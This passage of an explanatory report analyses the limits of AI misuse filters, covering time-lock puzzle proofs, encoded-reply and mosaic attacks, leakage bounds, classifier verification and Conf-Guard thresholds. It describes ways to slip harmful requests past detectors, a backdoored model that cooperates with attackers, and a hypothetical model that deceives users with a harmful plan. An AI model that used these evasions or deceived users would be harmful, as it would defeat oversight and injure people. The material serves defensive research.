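| Watermark | A particular company's model probably wrote or processed some of the text | Don't block on it, but use it to trace confirmed phishing |
| Detector of machine-written text | The style resembles that of a language model | Take no action on this signal alone |
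| False sender, suspicious link or unusual payment request | Somebody may be trying to deceive the recipient | Warn the recipient, hold the email or check with the supposed sender |

A missing watermark should never be treated as evidence that an email is legitimate. A person or an open-weight model may have written the text, or paraphrasing may have removed the watermark.

Tracing may be the best use of a watermark against phishing. Once other evidence shows that an email is fraudulent, the mail company can use the watermark to identify which provider to notify. Claude's watermark contains nothing about the user, but Anthropic could search its stored conversations for the text and find the account behind it, if it receives the report before deleting them.

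## What can be proved about detectors

Testing a detector shows how it handles the attacks tried in the test. A proof can cover every attack of a certain kind, including ones nobody has invented yet, but only if its assumptions hold. Some researchers have proved that certain detectors cannot exist, and others have proved guarantees for existing detectors. Both kinds of proof matter more to a provider when their assumptions closely match a real service.

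### A filter much weaker than the model

Providers usually screen prompts with a detector that needs far less computation than the main model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that for some models no such detector can work. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic puzzle that is quick to make but takes a long time to solve.

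The maker of the puzzle chooses two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, multiplies them to get *n*, and chooses a starting number *r*. The solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. A solver has to square *r*, take the remainder and repeat this *t* times. Extra processors don't help, because each step needs the result of the previous one. The maker knows *p* and *q*, and can therefore replace the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

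With *p* = 5, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker reduces the exponent from 1,024 to 24 and computes 2^24 mod 55, which is also 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and *t* at a million, the solver needs a million squarings, while the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications.

In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request behind such a puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and recover the request, but the filter doesn't. The theorem has five premises:

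- The filter is much faster than the model. Its running time stays below a fixed power of the model's, with an unspecified exponent smaller than 1. If the exponent were one half, a model that takes a trillion steps would defeat filters that take fewer than about a million.
- Nobody can solve the puzzle much faster without knowing *p* and *q*.
- Ordinary prompts vary a great deal, which leaves room to hide a message in the choice of words.
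- The filter has to let ordinary prompts through.
- The filter's developers can try out prompts on the model, but the filter has no access to the model's internals when it is in use.

Ball and colleagues conclude that for any varied source of ordinary prompts, there is a model for which no such filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from ordinary ones by more than a small margin. This model behaves normally on almost all ordinary prompts. The theorem does not show that every model has this weakness. The researchers designed the model in the proof to look for hidden puzzles, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived.

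They also prove versions that hold against much stronger filters, including ones slower than the model. These versions assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, through either a shared secret key or a public key. A model with a backdoor would meet this assumption. Paladin's hidden trigger is meant to help defenders, but a malicious developer could plant one to help attackers.

### Do the results of late 2026 change this?

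AI systems refuted a famous hypothesis about hard problems in October 2026 and soon afterwards found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, so it is worth checking whether the premises of proofs about detectors still hold.

The refuted claim, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula takes exponential time in the worst case (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproved it with a faster algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered. None of the theorems about filters assumes this hypothesis. A running time below exponential can also be impractically long. For example, 2^√*n* is about 10^30 steps when *n* = 10,000.

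The cryptographic weaknesses could matter more. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both companies had found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. A fast method of factoring would break the proof of the main theorem, because anyone who could quickly work out *p* and *q* from *n* would have the puzzle-maker's shortcut.

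The conclusion might hold even then. Researchers have built time-lock puzzles from lattices, a different branch of mathematics that may also resist quantum computers, though Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof would work with these puzzles. Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The version of the theorem with a shared secret key is safer still because it needs only functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. For a single harmful prompt, it needs no cryptographic assumption.

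### Defences outside the theorem

People sometimes exploit weaknesses that had seemed contrived. Ball and colleagues give the example of a flaw in programs on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, which seemed only theoretical until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. The example is a good reason not to ignore the theorem, but it doesn't make hidden puzzles likely. Most of the computation a language model does for each token runs in parallel, so an ordinary model would probably have to write out very long reasoning or run a program to complete a million squarings in sequence.

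A milder version of the problem already exists. Strong models can decode ciphers that weaker ones cannot, so a small detector may miss a disguised request that the main model can follow. It is unclear whether the theorem covers today's detectors. Anthropic's latest cascade uses about 1% of the main model's computation. That gap is much smaller than the one between a trillion steps and a million, but the theorem doesn't set a minimum gap.

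The premises also don't cover several defences. For example, the theorem about outside filters does not apply to a probe, because a probe uses the main model's activations. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals. Neither point proves that probes work, and adaptive attackers have evaded them.

A provider could instead use a filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues object that such a filter would also need to be made safe, and that anyone who had it could use it in place of the model. This objection is strong if the provider distrusts its own model, but weaker if the concern is misuse by customers, because the provider can have the model that answered also assess the conversation, as Anthropic does with self-assessment.

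The filter could also rewrite every prompt, which might destroy a hidden message. Ball and colleagues prove that this fails if some watermark survives the filter's edits, because an attacker could hide the message in the same way. Current watermarks survive small edits but rarely a full paraphrase, so this premise is doubtful for a filter that rewrites heavily. However, heavy rewriting would spoil prompts containing code or exact quotations.

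Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that check replies, although this task seems easier because the filter has more information. The limit holds even for filters with more computing power than the model. In this theorem, an imaginary oracle that stands for the real world decides which replies are harmful. The oracle finds messages hidden behind puzzles too hard for any practical filter, but a criminal could not solve those puzzles either. If a puzzle were easy enough for the criminal to solve, a filter with as much computing time could also solve it and read the message. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about people misusing a model. It is more relevant to a model that deceives its users, for instance by giving them a business plan whose harm becomes apparent only when someone carries it out.

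### Judging what a text does

Even without hidden messages, a detector can fail on a program that is in full view. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation. According to the theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

No detector can correctly judge every program as harmful or harmless. For any program A, someone can write a program B that runs A and then deletes the user's files. B is harmful only if A eventually finishes. A detector that judged every program correctly could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

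The theorem rules out a detector that is right about every program, but not one that is right about nearly all the programs people actually write, or one that blocks every program it can't show to be safe. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory, but they point out that reliable malware detection is still hard in practice.

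Their other theorem does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can follow instructions to encode its reply, that an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it, and that the filter doesn't know which codes the user knows. Any permitted text could be the coded form of a forbidden one. A filter that enforces the ban must therefore block everything or allow everything.

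The theorem's weak point is its assumption about codes. The model has to learn the code from somewhere, usually the prompt, so a detector that checks the prompt and reply together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, may have the information the theorem assumes it lacks. A user can also disguise the description of the code, and Rice's theorem again limits how well a detector can work out what the prompt's instructions do. But each extra disguise gives the model more chances to make mistakes.

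A single text that the detector misjudges is enough for both theorems. They don't establish how often such texts occur or how much work it takes to find one. An imperfect detector can still make a successful attack take much longer to find, as Anthropic's exchange classifier seems to have done. This can stop attackers who would give up before finding one.

### Permitted answers that add up to a forbidden one

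A detector that judged every individual reply correctly would still miss some misuse. Each function in a malicious program may be harmless by itself, and a user who knows how the parts fit together can request them in separate conversations. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic attack. Testers have split tasks this way to get help from Fable 5.1, and real espionage operations divide their work among many requests.

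Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring how much the answers teach an attacker, instead of asking whether any one of them is forbidden. Suppose the attacker wants the answer to a forbidden question and assigns the correct answer a probability of *p*₀ before using the model and *p*₁ afterwards. The leakage is

leakage = *p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98 with natural logarithms. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the ratio is the same but the leakage is only 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer.

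The researchers used this measure in a test where a small model sent questions to a larger one protected by Llama Guard 3. On dangerous biology, splitting up the questions leaked 0.95 on average for one of the small models, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak. Splitting them up also triggered the guard less often, with 0.34 flags per attack instead of 1.15.

A provider could try to limit the expected leakage of each answer to some value *ε*. Over *k* answers, the total is then at most

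*k* × *ε* + an extra term for how much the answers depend on one another

Even when the extra term is zero, 20 answers with a limit of 0.05 each can leak 1.0 in total. To keep the total at or below 0.1, the provider would have to limit each answer to 0.005.

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to withhold replies at random. If the limit is 0.005 and the most revealing question would leak 0.5, the provider can return the model's reply with probability 0.005 / 0.5, or 1%, and an empty reply otherwise. Honest users covered by the rule would then get only 1% of the usual benefit.

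Random withholding is a crude way to bound leakage, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every method that bounds it. An honest user can learn a lot only if the useful knowledge differs from what the attacker wants, or if the answers make the attacker more confident of something harmless. The limit hardly affects a novelist, since help with a plot reveals little about weapons. It is severe when a security engineer and an intruder want the same information about the same servers.

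These bounds are hard to use because nobody can list every possible attacker's beliefs or calculate the most revealing question. They also assume the worst case, in which the attacker asks the best questions and knows how to combine the answers. A real attacker may lack that expertise, though the model might supply some of it. A higher probability on a multiple-choice answer also doesn't mean that someone can build a weapon.

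The formula for *k* answers also assumes that the safeguard has no record of earlier conversations. Monitoring each account's history provides that record, and Glukhov and colleagues recommended it in 2023, along with access controls.

### Verifying part of a classifier

Proofs can also show that a detector works within stated limits. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to prove that a classifier flags every text in a region, including texts that nobody has tested. Such a region is hard to define from the wording of texts, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so they defined it by the classifier's activations.

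The last step of many classifiers works like a linear probe, with the score σ(*w* · *x* + *b*) for a list of activations *x*. The researchers ran known toxic texts through the classifier and drew a box around the resulting activations, with a lower limit *l*ᵢ and an upper limit *u*ᵢ for each one. The lowest total anywhere in the box is

*z*_min = Σ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*

If σ(*z*_min) is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. Suppose two activations have weights 2 and −1, and *b* is zero. If the first activation ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1, the lowest total is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, for a score of 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier therefore flags the whole box. If the second activation could reach 3, the lowest total would be −1 and the score 0.27, so the classifier would miss some points in the box.

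Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and found holes in all three. They did not test any deployed guard. The Llama result is less alarming than it looks. The classifier had caught all 100 toxic texts in an ordinary test, but some of the 10,000 texts used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. A single box around all the texts was therefore certain to contain a hole, and scoring those texts would have revealed the failures.

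The researchers also fitted bell-shaped probability distributions to the activations and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. At the threshold that best balanced errors in the ordinary test, it would flag 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100% but reduced precision in the ordinary test from 93% to 63%.

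These percentages are only as accurate as the fitted distributions. For Llama, the researchers had to ignore how the activations vary together, so the 80% may partly reflect a poor fit. The proofs also cover only the classifier's last step, so they give no guarantee against an attacker who finds wording that moves a harmful text's activations outside the region. The method is better suited to checking a classifier for weak areas than to certifying that a guard is safe.

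### Conf-Guard: a guarantee calibrated on past attacks

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) offers a more practical guarantee. It bounds the share of attacks that succeed over a whole conversation, but guarantees nothing about the hardest attack. The method is designed for jailbreaks that develop over several turns. It takes a safety score from any existing classifier, updates it at every turn and ends the conversation when the score falls to a threshold.

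The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to bound future errors. The provider collects *n* malicious conversations, marks the first harmful reply in each, and records the lowest safety score up to and including that reply. To stop at least a share *γ* of attacks in time, it sorts these scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold to the score at position (*n* + 1) × *γ*, rounded up.

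Suppose the lowest scores in nine malicious conversations are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.20, 0.28, 0.40 and 0.70, and the provider wants to stop 80% of attacks. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.40. If a new conversation scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.35 over three turns, Conf-Guard ends it before the user receives the third reply, because 0.35 is below the threshold.

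The guarantee follows from ranking. If the next attack comes from the same source as the nine in the collection, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. Eight of those places are at or below the threshold, so the chance of stopping the attack in time is 80%. The guarantee holds however the scores are distributed and however poor the classifier is.

A stricter guarantee needs more examples. To guarantee 99%, the provider needs at least 99 malicious conversations, because with fewer the formula gives a threshold that ends every conversation. The guarantee also holds only on average over the collections the provider might have drawn. With only nine conversations, there is about a one in five chance that the true rate is below 70%.

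The guarantee puts no limit on false positives. A detector that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it, so the quality of the score determines whether Conf-Guard is useful. Zhang and colleagues improved the score by combining a classifier's output with a measure of how unusual each message is compared with harmless ones.

With the threshold set to end 5% of harmless conversations, the best version let through between 3% and 13% of machine-generated attacks. On two datasets of attacks written by people, it let through 20% and 47%, while the best existing classifier let through 31% and 56%. Guaranteeing that the detector stops 95% of attacks written by people would therefore mean ending far more than 5% of harmless conversations, which few services could accept.

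The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the new attack could equally well have been one of those in the collection. Attackers can change tactics within a conversation without violating this assumption, but they violate it if they adopt new methods after the provider has set the threshold. For example, if attackers use a new method in half of all attacks, and Conf-Guard stops only 30% of those but still stops 80% of the rest, the overall rate falls from 80% to 55%.

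Zhang and colleagues tested whether the guarantee holds for new attack strategies by setting the threshold with some strategies and measuring performance on others. It held in most cases. They also found that when the strategies stayed the same, the guarantee held with as few as 15 malicious conversations, so a provider could recalibrate quickly after discovering a new strategy. Until then, the provider would have no guarantee against that strategy.
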